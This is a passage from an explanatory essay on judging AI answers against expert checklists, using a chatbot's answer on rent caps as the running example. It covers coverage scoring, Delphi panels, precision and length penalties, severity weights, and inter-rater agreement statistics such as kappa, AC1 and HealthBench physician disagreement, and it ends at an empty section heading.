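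### One pooled score or one for each expert

Researchers can score the answer against each expert's list separately and average the results instead of merging the lists. The rent answer contains everything the economist and the builder named, half of what the treasurer and the housing officer named, and a quarter of what the lawyer named. The average is 65%, close to the 63% from pooled weights.

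Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, found that the two approaches gave almost the same results on data from the 2006 TREC tests. They point out that pooled weights make sense if some facts are important whoever is asking, while separate scores make sense if importance depends on the person. An advantage of separate scores is that each represents a real person, whereas a pooled list represents what they call a "mythical average user".

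Pooling judgments is adequate to rank systems, but a report on what an answer omitted should also include each expert's score. From an average of 65%, readers can't tell that the answer is complete by the economist's standard but omits three-quarters of what the lawyer considers relevant.

### How many experts it takes to find a consideration

A rule can only combine what somebody on the panel has named. If each expert has a probability p of naming a consideration, the chance that one expert misses it is 1 − p. The chance that n experts all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is:

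1 − (1 − p)^n

If each expert has a 30% chance of naming a consideration, the chance that at least one names it is 83% with five experts and 97% with ten. Rarer considerations need far larger panels. If each expert's chance is 10%, five experts have a 41% chance of finding the consideration, and it takes 29 to reach 95%.

Many considerations seem to be rare. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 distinct units in four 100-word summaries and about 60 in ten. They cite an earlier study by van Halteren and Teufel in which 50 summaries of a single 600-word document produced 256 separate facts, with new ones still appearing as the researchers added summaries. A large enough panel can settle which considerations are the main ones, but it will probably never produce a complete list.

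The formula also requires the experts to be independent, meaning that one expert's failure to name a point doesn't change the chance that the next will name it. Shared training breaks this condition. Suppose there are two schools of housing experts, and each member of one school names a certain consideration 60% of the time, while nobody in the other ever does. Across both schools p is 30%, so the formula gives an 83% chance that at least one of five experts will name it. But if all five come from one school, and the researcher doesn't know which school's members name the consideration, the chance is only about 49%. With ten experts it is still only about 50%, because a panel from the wrong school will miss the point however large it is. Taking three experts from one school and two from the other raises the chance to 89%.

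Adding a sixth economist to a panel of five therefore probably helps less than adding its first tenants' lawyer, even if the economist is the better expert. Wu and colleagues saw gains when models from different companies reviewed one another's advice, which is consistent with this.

### The Delphi method

RAND/UCLA panellists meet before they rate the items again. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts revise their judgments over several rounds without meeting. A coordinator sends each expert a questionnaire, then sends everyone a summary of the replies, usually the median or the number of votes and often the reasons, without revealing who said what. The experts answer again, and this repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity is supposed to keep people from deferring to a senior colleague or defending a position just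 because they took it in public.

In the rent example, the second questionnaire would list all eight considerations, and the lawyer could explain why eviction belongs among them. If the economist and the builder then added eviction to their own lists, it would have five mentions instead of three, and the chatbot's coverage under the unanimity rule would fall from 100% to 50%.

You can't tell from the experts' final votes why the economist and the builder added eviction. They may not have thought of it before, in which case the second list is better than the first, or they may have added it because three colleagues had, in which case the panel has only become more uniform.

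Delphi makes experts' estimates converge. In an early trial that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. At first the highest estimate was 100 times the lowest, and by the end it was about twice the lowest. Nobody could check whether the final estimates were more accurate.

Delphi has done fairly well where researchers could check its accuracy. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate judgments in 12 studies, less accurate in two and level in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and level in two. Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review was more sceptical. It concluded that Delphi is very good at producing consensus, but that the consensus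 comes more from pressure to conform than from real agreement.

The pressure may come partly from the kind of feedback. In an experiment Rowe and Wright published in 1996, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. A panel on relevance should therefore circulate the lawyer's argument about eviction, preferably before anyone sees the vote.

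Some evidence also suggests that people drift towards a list they have been shown. Pradeep and colleagues compared assessors who edited a list drafted by a language model with assessors who wrote their own, and measured how closely each group's ranking of AI systems matched a fully automatic one. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the editors' ranking scored 0.83 and the writers' 0.73, with 20 topics for each group. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the draft may have anchored the editors, although the two groups worked on different topics.

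Evidence about Delphi's accuracy comes mostly from questions whose answers can be checked, such as estimates of a quantity or forecasts of an event. There is no such check for whether eviction belongs in a reply about rent caps. Extra rounds should correct oversights and misreadings, but a rise from three votes to five doesn't by itself show that eviction is more relevant. Researchers should publish the first-round votes so that readers can see how much of the agreement was there at the start.

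### Why coverage needs a counterweight

If answers are scored only on coverage, saying more can never lower an answer's score. Voorhees notes that a system could get a perfect score on every question by returning the entire document collection. A chatbot could cover almost any list about rent caps by writing 10,000 words, but the resident who asked would be no better off.

The usual counterweight is precision, the share of an answer's content that belongs there. But to calculate it, somebody has to count everything in the answer, and Voorhees's assessors found this unworkable. She used length instead. An answer may have 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed nugget it contains, including those that aren't vital. Within that allowance its precision is 1, and beyond it precision is the allowance divided by the length. A single formula combines precision (P) with coverage (R, for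 recall):

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

A higher β gives coverage more influence. TREC first set β to 5 and later to 3. Suppose the rent answer has 2,000 characters and the three majority items count as vital. The answer contains four listed considerations, so its allowance is 400 characters and its precision is 0.2. Its coverage is 2/3. With β at 3, the score is 0.54, and halving the answer's length without losing a consideration raises it to 0.63. With β at 1, which gives coverage and precision equal influence, the same cut raises the score from 0.31 to 0.50.

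An allowance of 100 characters per point is strict for ordinary prose. When TREC assessors answered questions themselves, their average precision was only 0.427, according to *Human Question Answering Performance*, possibly because their answers were longer than the allowance. The assessors still did better than the automatic systems.

Recent TREC tests of AI answers cap the length and score only coverage. The cap was 400 words in 2024 and 1,024 in 2026. It prevents very long answers, but the scoring still rewards filling the available space because it doesn't penalize padding. Zendel and colleagues found that longer reports tended to have higher coverage on the same topic, with average correlations from 0.42 to 0.72. Better systems may write more, so the correlation doesn't prove that padding raises scores.

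Readers did not always prefer the reports with more coverage. In one batch, assessors compared reports side by side, and on 13 of 17 topics they favoured one of the team's systems over another that had higher coverage. The favoured system's reports averaged 805 words, against 951 for the other's, and were easier to read on every topic. On a topic about school safety, the favoured system's report contained a third of the listed items and the other's contained five-sixths, yet the favoured system won 13 of its 14 comparisons with rival reports and the other won 6 of 14. Zendel and colleagues could not explain the preference, because neither length nor readability predicted its size from topic to topic. The preference reversed in a second batch, in which assessors drew up lists of facts before comparing reports, but that difference was not statistically significant and the topics had also changed.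 Either readers value something that coverage doesn't measure, or they fail to notice what is missing.

Other tests pair coverage with a different check. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a score that combines coverage with the share of sentences that the cited sources support. This discourages unsupported claims but not well-sourced digressions. Wu and colleagues combine coverage with precision, but they calculate precision only from recommendations that match an option in their pool, so padding outside the pool doesn't lower the score. When they tried a penalty for length, the ranking of models hardly changed.

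Experts can also name irrelevant material in advance. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a legal and financial benchmark, experts weight each criterion from −10 to +10, with negative weights for content that makes an answer worse. One criterion, for example, penalises discussion of a section of the US tax code that has no bearing on the question. Some of the models tested wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring ones but scored lower. Experts can only penalise digressions they foresee, so some limit on length is still necessary.

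### Severity weights

The number of experts who mention a point may have little to do with how much harm its omission would cause. Wu and colleagues instead weight errors by harm, counting a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24.

Suppose the rent panel rates leaving out eviction as a severe error, leaving out construction, repairs or the city's legal power as moderate, and the other four omissions as mild. The list now has a total weight of 52, and the chatbot's answer contains 18 of it, so its coverage falls from 63% to 35%. Adding one sentence about eviction would raise coverage from 35% to 81% with these severity weights, compared with 63% to 79% when weighting by mentions.

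The size of the fall depends on the ratio between the weights, and there is no obvious way to decide how many mild omissions equal a severe one. PRBench's positive weights run only from 1 to 10. If the rent panel used 2, 5 and 10 for its three levels, coverage would be 42%. Wu and colleagues searched for weights that gave a stable ranking of models and chose the lowest that did. This method is sensible for comparing models, but it doesn't show that a severe omission is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Wu and colleagues also report the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error, which doesn't depend on the ratio.

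## How far experts agree, and on what

Studies that use expert panels usually report how well the experts agreed, and the figures vary widely. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, three experts gave the same verdict on 99.7% of the criteria they checked. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that a scientist reviewing a paper for a journal raises only about a quarter of another reviewer's criticisms. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the experts had to decide.

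The housing economist and the tenants' lawyer can agree in three ways. They agree on *naming* if both include eviction when each writes a list alone. They agree on *endorsement* if the economist, shown the lawyer's point about eviction, accepts that it belongs. They agree on *containment* if they give the same answer when asked whether the chatbot has mentioned eviction by writing that some tenants "may have to move".

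Agreement on one of these is weak evidence of agreement on the others. The economist and the lawyer each named four considerations, and only lost construction was on both lists. Their overlap, the number of items both selected divided by the number that either did, is therefore one in seven, or 14%. But the economist might accept all of the lawyer's points on seeing them, and the two might always agree on which points the chatbot's answer contains. A paper could then accurately report their agreement as 14% or 100%, depending on which kind it measured.

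### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages have a further problem, which is that two experts who ticked items at random would still agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the experts agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

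Suppose two experts each judge 100 items and mark 90 of them relevant:

| | Second expert: relevant | Second expert: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: relevant | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First expert: not relevant | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two people each mark 90 of 100 items relevant, and they agree on 84. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the items, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. If each had marked 50 items relevant and they still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, 0.11 is "slight" agreement and 0.68 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary.

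Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It often affects reference lists because someone has usually chosen the items carefully, so most of them deserve a yes. In an extreme case from *ragR* (2026), two annotators checked 30 statements and differed on one, but kappa was 0 because one of them had said yes to everything. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of scientists agreed 88.0% of the time on whether a criticism had enough evidence, with a kappa of 0.12.

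A low kappa is still informative here. The two experts in the table each rejected ten items, but only two of these were the same, and chance alone would have produced one. They agree that most of the pool belongs but hardly agree on what to leave out. This disagreement is a serious problem for choosing a short list of essentials, but a minor one for checking that a long list is broadly sound.

The statistician Kilem Gwet devised an alternative, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items marked relevant. This estimate is at most 0.5. In the example it is 0.18, so AC1 is 0.66 / 0.82, or about 0.80.

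AC1 values can't be compared with kappa values or described with kappa's labels, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns. People do both anyway, which usually makes agreement look better when both experts accept most items. For one pair of raters in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorders, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, which would turn "moderate" agreement into "substantial" without any change in the ratings. AC1 can also be high when one expert's rejections are unrelated to the other's. If the two experts in the table had agreed only as often as chance predicts, with 81 items accepted by both and one rejected by both, kappa would be 0 but AC1 would still be 0.78. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the four counts.

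### Whether experts accept what is on the list

The endorsement figure for PRBench, the legal and financial benchmark, is well documented. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals to write questions that they or their clients would actually ask, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience.

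The instructions required each criterion to be correct, test a single point, allow a yes-or-no verdict and include all the information a grader would need. Together, the criteria were supposed to cover every aspect of a perfect answer without repetition. The expert had to place each criterion on one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", before giving it a weight. A second expert then reviewed and edited the draft, and software checked that it followed the rules.

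Finally, an expert who had not written the task marked each criterion on the finished list "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and gave a short written reason. Across all tasks, these reviewers agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

This is good evidence that the lists contain little that is wrong or irrelevant. But it is an acceptance rate, not a measure of agreement between two independent verdicts, because the author endorsed every criterion by writing it. Kappa would be 0 whatever the reviewer thought, for the same reason as in *ragR*.

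The figure is very weak evidence about missing criteria, since a reviewer cannot mark "disagree" beside a criterion that nobody wrote. The median legal list has 17 criteria. Deleting five at random would probably leave agreement on the other twelve at about 94%, and deleting the five most contentious would raise it. In the rent example, the lawyer could endorse all four of the economist's points, giving the list a perfect score even though it omits eviction, the city's legal power and enforcement. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts to be exhaustive, but the 93.9% doesn't measure whether they were.

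Other endorsement figures are fairly high, such as the close agreement among NOHARM's physicians on clear-cut options, but they seem to depend on how the request to raters is worded. For *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of questions about clinical nutrition in Indonesia, a single nutritionist wrote each reference answer, so there is no second answer to compare it with. Other raters later reviewed 50 of the answers. They ticked a box to flag three as faulty and criticized two more in writing without ticking it, which raises the share with a complaint from 6% to 10%.

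Acceptance was lower for claims that something was missing. In *Directed Graph-alignment Approach for Identification of Gaps in Short Answers* (2025), one annotator marked the gaps in students' answers and a second checked the markings, agreeing with 71% to 83.7% of them, depending on the collection. Here too, nobody counted the gaps the first annotator missed.

### Whether an answer contains an item

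Experts judging containment have both the criterion and the answer in front of them, and in *MKA* they agreed almost unanimously. The three experts worked separately and didn't know which AI system had produced the work. The researchers also kept a balance of passes and failures, so a skewed mix of verdicts cannot explain the agreement. Agreement was lower in PRBench, where two experts grading AI answers to 101 tasks had a kappa of 0.589. The criteria probably account for the difference, since it is easier to agree on whether a report contains a particular figure than on whether it explains a risk adequately.

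The most detailed evidence on containment comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and an AI response to it, then decided whether the response met one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed about 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion.

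The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the observed disagreement rate of 22.5% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. The physicians' agreement was much better than chance but much worse than that of *MKA*'s experts.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the differences between verdicts come from. They counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, and divided the variation into three parts:

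- 2.4% comes from the physician. Some are more lenient than others across the board, but not by much.
- 15.8% comes from the criterion. Some criteria are easier to meet than others.
- 81.8% is the residual, which is whatever remains after allowing for who graded the answer and which criterion they used.

The residual reflects both differences between AI answers and disagreement between physicians. For example, one answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, another doesn't, and both physicians notice. Judging from the overall rate of disagreement, these differences make up about a quarter of the residual. The rest comes from physicians who applied the same criterion to the same answer and reached different verdicts, for reasons other than how strict they generally are. One physician may be demanding about drug doses and relaxed about follow-up visits, while a colleague is the reverse.

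Or a physician might have decided differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell these explanations apart, because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study of pathologists who read the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

The 15.8% concerns how often answers pass, and a criterion that nearly every answer fails may cause no disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. Deleting a small set of badly written criteria would therefore not eliminate the disagreement.

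Missing information did make a clear difference. In a separate process, a group had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain, and on 28.0% where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. The odds of disagreement (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were 2.55 times as high in the second group. But where the only uncertainty was medical, because the evidence does not settle the matter, the rate was 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

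That last result is surprising, since one would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine has no firm answer. A possible explanation is that they can agree that the evidence is unclear and on whether the AI's answer made that clear. But when the patient's age or medication is missing, each doctor has to assume those details, and their assumptions may differ. Similarly, on the rent question, a lawyer who assumes that state law forbids rent caps will judge an answer differently from one who assumes that it allows them.

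The finding needs some caution because the physicians did not regrade the same questions with the missing context added. The comparison is between different questions, which may also have had different criteria. Disagreement was 30.0% among cases about seeking context and 19.2% among those about expressing uncertainty. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes have some other cause.

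The data have other limits. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so when they disagreed, we can't tell whether one was an outlier or the profession is evenly split. The data also don't include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the kinds of cases each physician graded. They found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but they acknowledge that such a rough guess could easily hide a real effect.

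### Whether experts would name the same items

Few studies have directly measured how often experts independently name the same things as relevant. None of the agreement figures for PRBench or HealthBench measures this, because the experts were responding to existing criteria. Studies of search engines compare which documents different assessors choose, but the assessors choose from a set they are given.

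Agreement is hard to measure partly because it can be hard to decide when two experts have named the same thing. In the study of students' answers, two experts looked at a reply to a question about what muscles do. One wrote that the missing part was "is to move bones" and the other wrote "move bones". An exact-match program would count this as a disagreement, so the researchers gave up on kappa. A more basic problem is that kappa requires a count of the items neither expert selected, and that number is unlimited when people write lists from scratch. Overlap avoids this problem because it ignores whatever neither expert named.

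Someone still has to decide how alike two items must be to count as a match, and that decision can change the result severalfold. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared lists written by AI models with HealthBench's expert lists for 105 questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI lists scored about 0.5 when partial resemblance earned partial credit, and as low as 0.1 under a stricter definition of a match. Any figure for naming is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule.

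Kim and colleagues' work on peer review comes closest to measuring expert agreement directly. They took the reviews that *Nature* and its sister journals had received for 82 papers and split them into separate criticisms. They counted two criticisms as a match if both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. A language model did the matching, and the researchers corrected for its errors using 164 pairs that people had labelled.

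On average, one human reviewer's criticisms covered 25.8% of another's. The figure rose to 43.8% when any two remarks about the same part of the paper counted as a match, whatever the complaint. If two reviewers write equally long lists, coverage of 25.8% means an overlap of about 15%, almost the same as for the economist and the lawyer.

Yet when Kim and colleagues had scientists from the relevant subfields judge the criticisms, the scientists considered 92.3% of those from each paper's best-rated reviewer correct, and 79.1% of those from the lowest-rated. A reviewer who missed three-quarters of a colleague's points would therefore probably have accepted most of them after reading them. This is the strongest evidence available that experts can endorse most of each other's points even when their lists overlap little, and that the small overlap comes largely from what experts happen to think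 of or choose to mention.

The exact figures may not apply to AI answers. Editors often deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, which lowers the overlap, and there is more to criticise in a long scientific paper than to consider in a question about rent caps. Five housing economists would presumably overlap more. But a second expert's approval of a list does not show that the list captured what that expert would have written.

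*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence, from software documentation. Maintainers of open-source projects set criteria for good changes to their documentation, and AI models separately listed criteria for the same changes. The models' lists covered 90.9% of the maintainers' criteria, but the maintainers' lists covered only 59.8% of the models'. More than half of the 137 criteria that the maintainers lacked were routine checks, which reviewers often don't bother to state. When the maintainers later saw the models' lists, they often agreed with criteria they had not thought of, though Liu and colleagues describe this follow-up as limited and give no count. Only one maintainer reviewed each project, so the study doesn't show whether two maintainers would have named the same criteria.

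A much larger set of suitable data already exists. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), Shah, Hines and colleagues had two clinicians independently write a list for each of 823 medical encounters, to judge an AI system's notes about them. They used each list to rank ten AI-written notes and compared the rankings. The median correlation was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the version of the AI system, which means the two lists put roughly 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order. They did not report how many items the two lists shared.

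Agreement in ranking doesn't show whether the clinicians named the same considerations. Two lists can produce the same ranking of notes while emphasising different things, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and similar lists can produce different rankings if the notes are all about equally good. Agreement was lower for the later versions of the system, whose notes were better and therefore harder to tell apart. Measuring the overlap between the lists would be a far more direct test than any published so far, but it would take some care, because every list had to include an item on completeness and one on repetition, and clinicians could start from a partly completed list.

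### What lowers disagreement

The HealthBench results suggest that experts would agree more if questions included more context. "Should our city cap rents?" would leave less room for dispute if it specified the city, whether the cap would apply to new tenancies, and who was asking. The benefit would probably be modest, because missing context explains little of the disagreement, but adding a few facts takes almost no effort.

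Written definitions of importance may also help by stopping people from using the same word for different things, but they can't remove differences in taste. Experts who accept the same item can still differ about how much it matters. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on whether it was significant, marginal or not worth raising, even though they had a definition of each level. The maintainers in Liu and colleagues' study also had different priorities for everything short of a critical defect. Some cared most about style, and some wanted thorough coverage where others preferred a short, simple page.

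The evidence that definitions make ratings more consistent is weak. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written medical notes, used a written scale of severity. A physician and a pair of AI graders gave 14 of 20 errors the same grade and differed by at most one grade on the other six. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small, the physician had written the scale, and nobody graded the errors without it for comparison. Akyürek and colleagues believe that choosing a level before a weight made PRBench's weights more consistent, but they don't report testing this.

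Adding examples and context to grading criteria improved agreement between people and automated graders in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), though the effect depended on the subject and the grader. Examples would probably help human experts too, but this result doesn't show that.

Several obvious ways to reduce disagreement achieve very little. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians whose grading was unusual, but removing their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Concentrating on less contentious fields of medicine would not do much either, because no two of the 26 specialties they compared differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed more about criteria that called for a value judgment than about factual ones, but the wording of the criteria and the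 length of the answers together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

Having AI models clarify the criteria can give a false impression of progress. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that rewrote unclear criteria without consulting human ratings. AI judges then agreed with one another more, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. Editing alone does not explain the increase, because rewriting the same number of randomly chosen clauses produced little of it.

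## What disagreement does to a finding of omission

Suppose two experts each list ten considerations that belong in an answer, and six are on both lists. Together they name 14, so their overlap is 6/14, or 43%. A chatbot's answer that contains everything on the first expert's list and nothing else scores 100% by that list and 60% by the second. The first expert finds no omissions and the second finds four, even though both agree about what the answer contains.

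The second expert would do no better than the chatbot. If they wrote up their own ten considerations as an answer, it would score 60% by the first expert's list. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know how well experts score by one another's lists. When two lists are equally long, the overlap (J) gives this directly:

coverage = 2J / (1 + J)

The two experts may agree that the four missing considerations are relevant, since experts often accept points they did not name. If each expert accepts everything on the other's list, their joint list has 14 considerations, the answer covers 71% of them, and both agree that it omits four. If the first expert rejects all four, only the second considers them omissions. Only a vote on each item can show which case applies.

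### Three graders and ten answers

A small experiment shows how much scores can vary in practice. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from 238 business school cases. Language models turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and another model graded AI answers against it. To validate this method, three people with experience of grading business school work graded the same AI answers to ten questions. For each question, each grader wrote their own checklist before seeing the AI's answer or the automated checklist, then graded the answer against their own checklist.

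The graders' lists had 10.7 criteria on average, and two lists for the same question typically differed in length by 3.6. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other. One answer met none of one grader's criteria (0%) and all of another's (100%).

The graders disagreed this much even though they could all read the instructor's solution while writing their lists. Experts who had only the question would probably differ more. But ten questions are a very small sample, and the scores depend on more than which considerations each grader chose. Patel and colleagues found wider gaps where graders differed in how finely they divided their criteria or how much they required before giving credit. They don't report how many criteria the lists shared.

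The graders were much more tolerant of the automated checklists than one would expect from these scores. They rated every checklist acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 96% of comparisons with their own lists they called the two strongly aligned or "divergent but valid". Evidently, a grader can accept another list as reasonable even when it produces different scores from their own.

Patel and colleagues conclude that their automated scores are suitable for tracking relative progress, but say that the results do not establish exact agreement with human graders. This limit is sensible, and it relies on an old argument from search-engine testing that is the best reply to the view that disagreement makes expert judgments useless.

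### The argument from stable rankings

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether disagreement between assessors changes which search system scores higher. In the TREC-4 test, each topic described what somebody wanted to find, and the person who wrote it also judged which documents were relevant. Two other assessors then judged a sample of the same documents, up to 200 that the topic's writer had accepted and 200 that the writer had rejected. NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, used 14 assessors in all.

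With three sets of judgments for each of 48 topics, she could score every system under any mixture of assessors, taking the author's judgments for one topic and a colleague's for the next. She compared the rankings from 100,000 random mixtures using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average tau was 0.938, so changing the assessors reversed only about 3% of pairs on average.

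Later papers give several figures for this study that seem to conflict because they measure different things. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reanalyses the data and explains some of the differences. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (Urbano, Marrero and colleagues, 2012), which covers a search experiment with students, gives other figures, as do Parry and colleagues.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
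|---|---|---|
| 0.42 and 0.49 | Overlap between the topic's author and each of the other two assessors, on the sample they rejudged | *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* |
| 0.30 and 0.35 | The same two overlaps, estimated for all the pooled documents | *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* |
| 0.30 to 0.49 | Range of overlaps, with the lowest probably for all three assessors at once | Urbano and colleagues |
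| 0.33 | Overlap in the later TREC-6 test, between the official assessors and a university team | *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* |
| 0.36 | Overlap, with no basis stated | Parry and colleagues |
| 0.938 | Average tau between rankings | *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* |
| 0.890 | Tau between rankings, with no basis stated | Parry and colleagues |

The estimates for all the pooled documents are lower because the sample included about 91% of the documents the author had accepted but only 14% of those the author had rejected. The sample therefore missed many documents that the author had rejected but a colleague would have accepted.

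By the sample figures, these assessors disagreed about as much as the two experts with ten considerations each, though on some topics they disagreed far more. *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013), a class blog about the paper, quotes its account of Topic 219. The topic's author accepted 133 documents, but one colleague rejected 78 of them and the other rejected all 133. Even with such disagreements, the overall rankings hardly changed.

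In her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees says that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor, but comparisons between systems almost always come out the same. She reports similar results for other topics, measures and groups of assessors. The finding holds for short answers as well as documents. According to *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, rankings based on a single judge in the 1999 TREC question-answering test had an average tau correlation of 0.956 with the official rankings, which used three judges per question.

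### Why rankings survive, and when they don't

One reason is that disagreement mostly concerns borderline documents, which search systems tend to rank below those that everybody accepts. Another is that averaging over many questions reduces the effect of changing experts. Suppose that replacing one expert with another typically moves the gap between two models' coverage by 20 points on a single question, as often in one model's favour as in the other's. If these movements are independent across questions, the average gap typically moves by 20 points divided by the square root of the number of questions. That is 4 points with 25 questions, 2 points with 100, and 0.8 points with 615.

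Patel and colleagues had three language models grade the same answers from three AI systems, using the same checklists. The graders ranked the systems in the same order on only 35% of individual questions, but all three produced the same ranking over all 615 questions. Because the checklists were fixed, the graders disagreed only about what the answers contained, but averaging should work the same way for independent disagreement about the checklists.

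A lean shared by the whole panel does not average out. If *s* is the typical random movement on one question, *n* is the number of questions, and *b* is the amount by which the panel's lean favours one model, the typical error is:

√(b² + s²/n)

With random variation of 20 points per question and a consistent lean of 5, the error is about 5.4 points after 100 questions and still about 5 after 10,000. General strictness matters less, because an expert who demands more of every answer lowers both models' scores. An expert distorts the comparison more by favouring something that one model does better than the other.

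Suppose model A covers 80% of the economic considerations about rent caps and 40% of the legal ones, while model B covers 60% and 80%. If economists write lists that are 80% economic and 20% legal, A scores 72% and B scores 64%. If tenants' lawyers write lists that are 30% economic and 70% legal, B scores 74% and A scores 52%. Dividing the economists into two groups and comparing their rankings would not reveal that the result depends on which profession writes the lists, because A would score higher on both groups' lists.

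A high tau is therefore evidence against a shared lean only if the panels differ in ways that matter to the result. The comparison with a university team in TREC-6 partly met this condition. But those assessors were judging which news stories were about a topic, and there was little reason for their opinions to favour one search system over another. On rent caps, the economists and the lawyers have different ideas of what the question is about. In her slides, Voorhees calls bias "much worse than incompleteness" and prefers a small, fair set of judgments to a larger one that may be biased. She was discussing which documents to judge, but the same preference makes sense for panels.

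The argument starts to weaken in more recent tests. Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a collection of 43 queries from 2019, with two of eight search researchers judging each query. The overlap was only 0.15, but tau was still 0.897, so about 5% of pairs changed order. Overlap was low mostly because two judges counted as agreeing only if they chose the same one of four grades. When the grades are reduced to relevant or not relevant, overlap is between 0.45 and 0.48, about as high as in the 2000 study.

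But some systems moved a lot, especially those based on large language models or trained to imitate them. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly. Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems have become fitted to the original judges' opinions, since researchers have probably tested systems on this collection hundreds of times and tend to build on whatever scored well. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Parry and colleagues think the GPT-4o systems most likely fell because GPT-4o is sensitive to the order in which it receives documents, and RankZephyr, a system trained to be less sensitive to this, often rose.

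The researchers also scored the new human judgments as if they came from a search system. On a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, the humans scored about 0.81 and the best systems score 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher might only be better at predicting the first judges' tastes. The gap was wider for recall, the share of relevant documents found. Among documents the researchers had judged, the human rankings found 75% to 86% of the relevant ones, depending on how the judgments were combined, while the four systems compared found 65% to 69%. A system that scores clearly below a second person is probably missing things that matter to more than one judge.

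Small tests are less stable. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023), a second assessor judged 12 topics in Chinese, 8 in Persian and 8 in Russian. The counts imply overlaps of 41% for Chinese, 40% for Russian and 9% for Persian. In some comparisons tau fell to between about 0.5 and 0.65, so between a sixth and a quarter of pairs changed order. With so few topics, it is hard to tell how much of this came from low agreement and how much from too little averaging. Studies that need experts to write a list for each question are likely to have both problems.

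It also matters whether experts accept too much or too little. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* summarises simulations by Carterette and Soboroff in which rankings remained stable when assessors accepted too few documents but were disrupted when they accepted too many. This is a reason to be wary of reference lists that include everything any expert named.

### "This answer omitted eviction"

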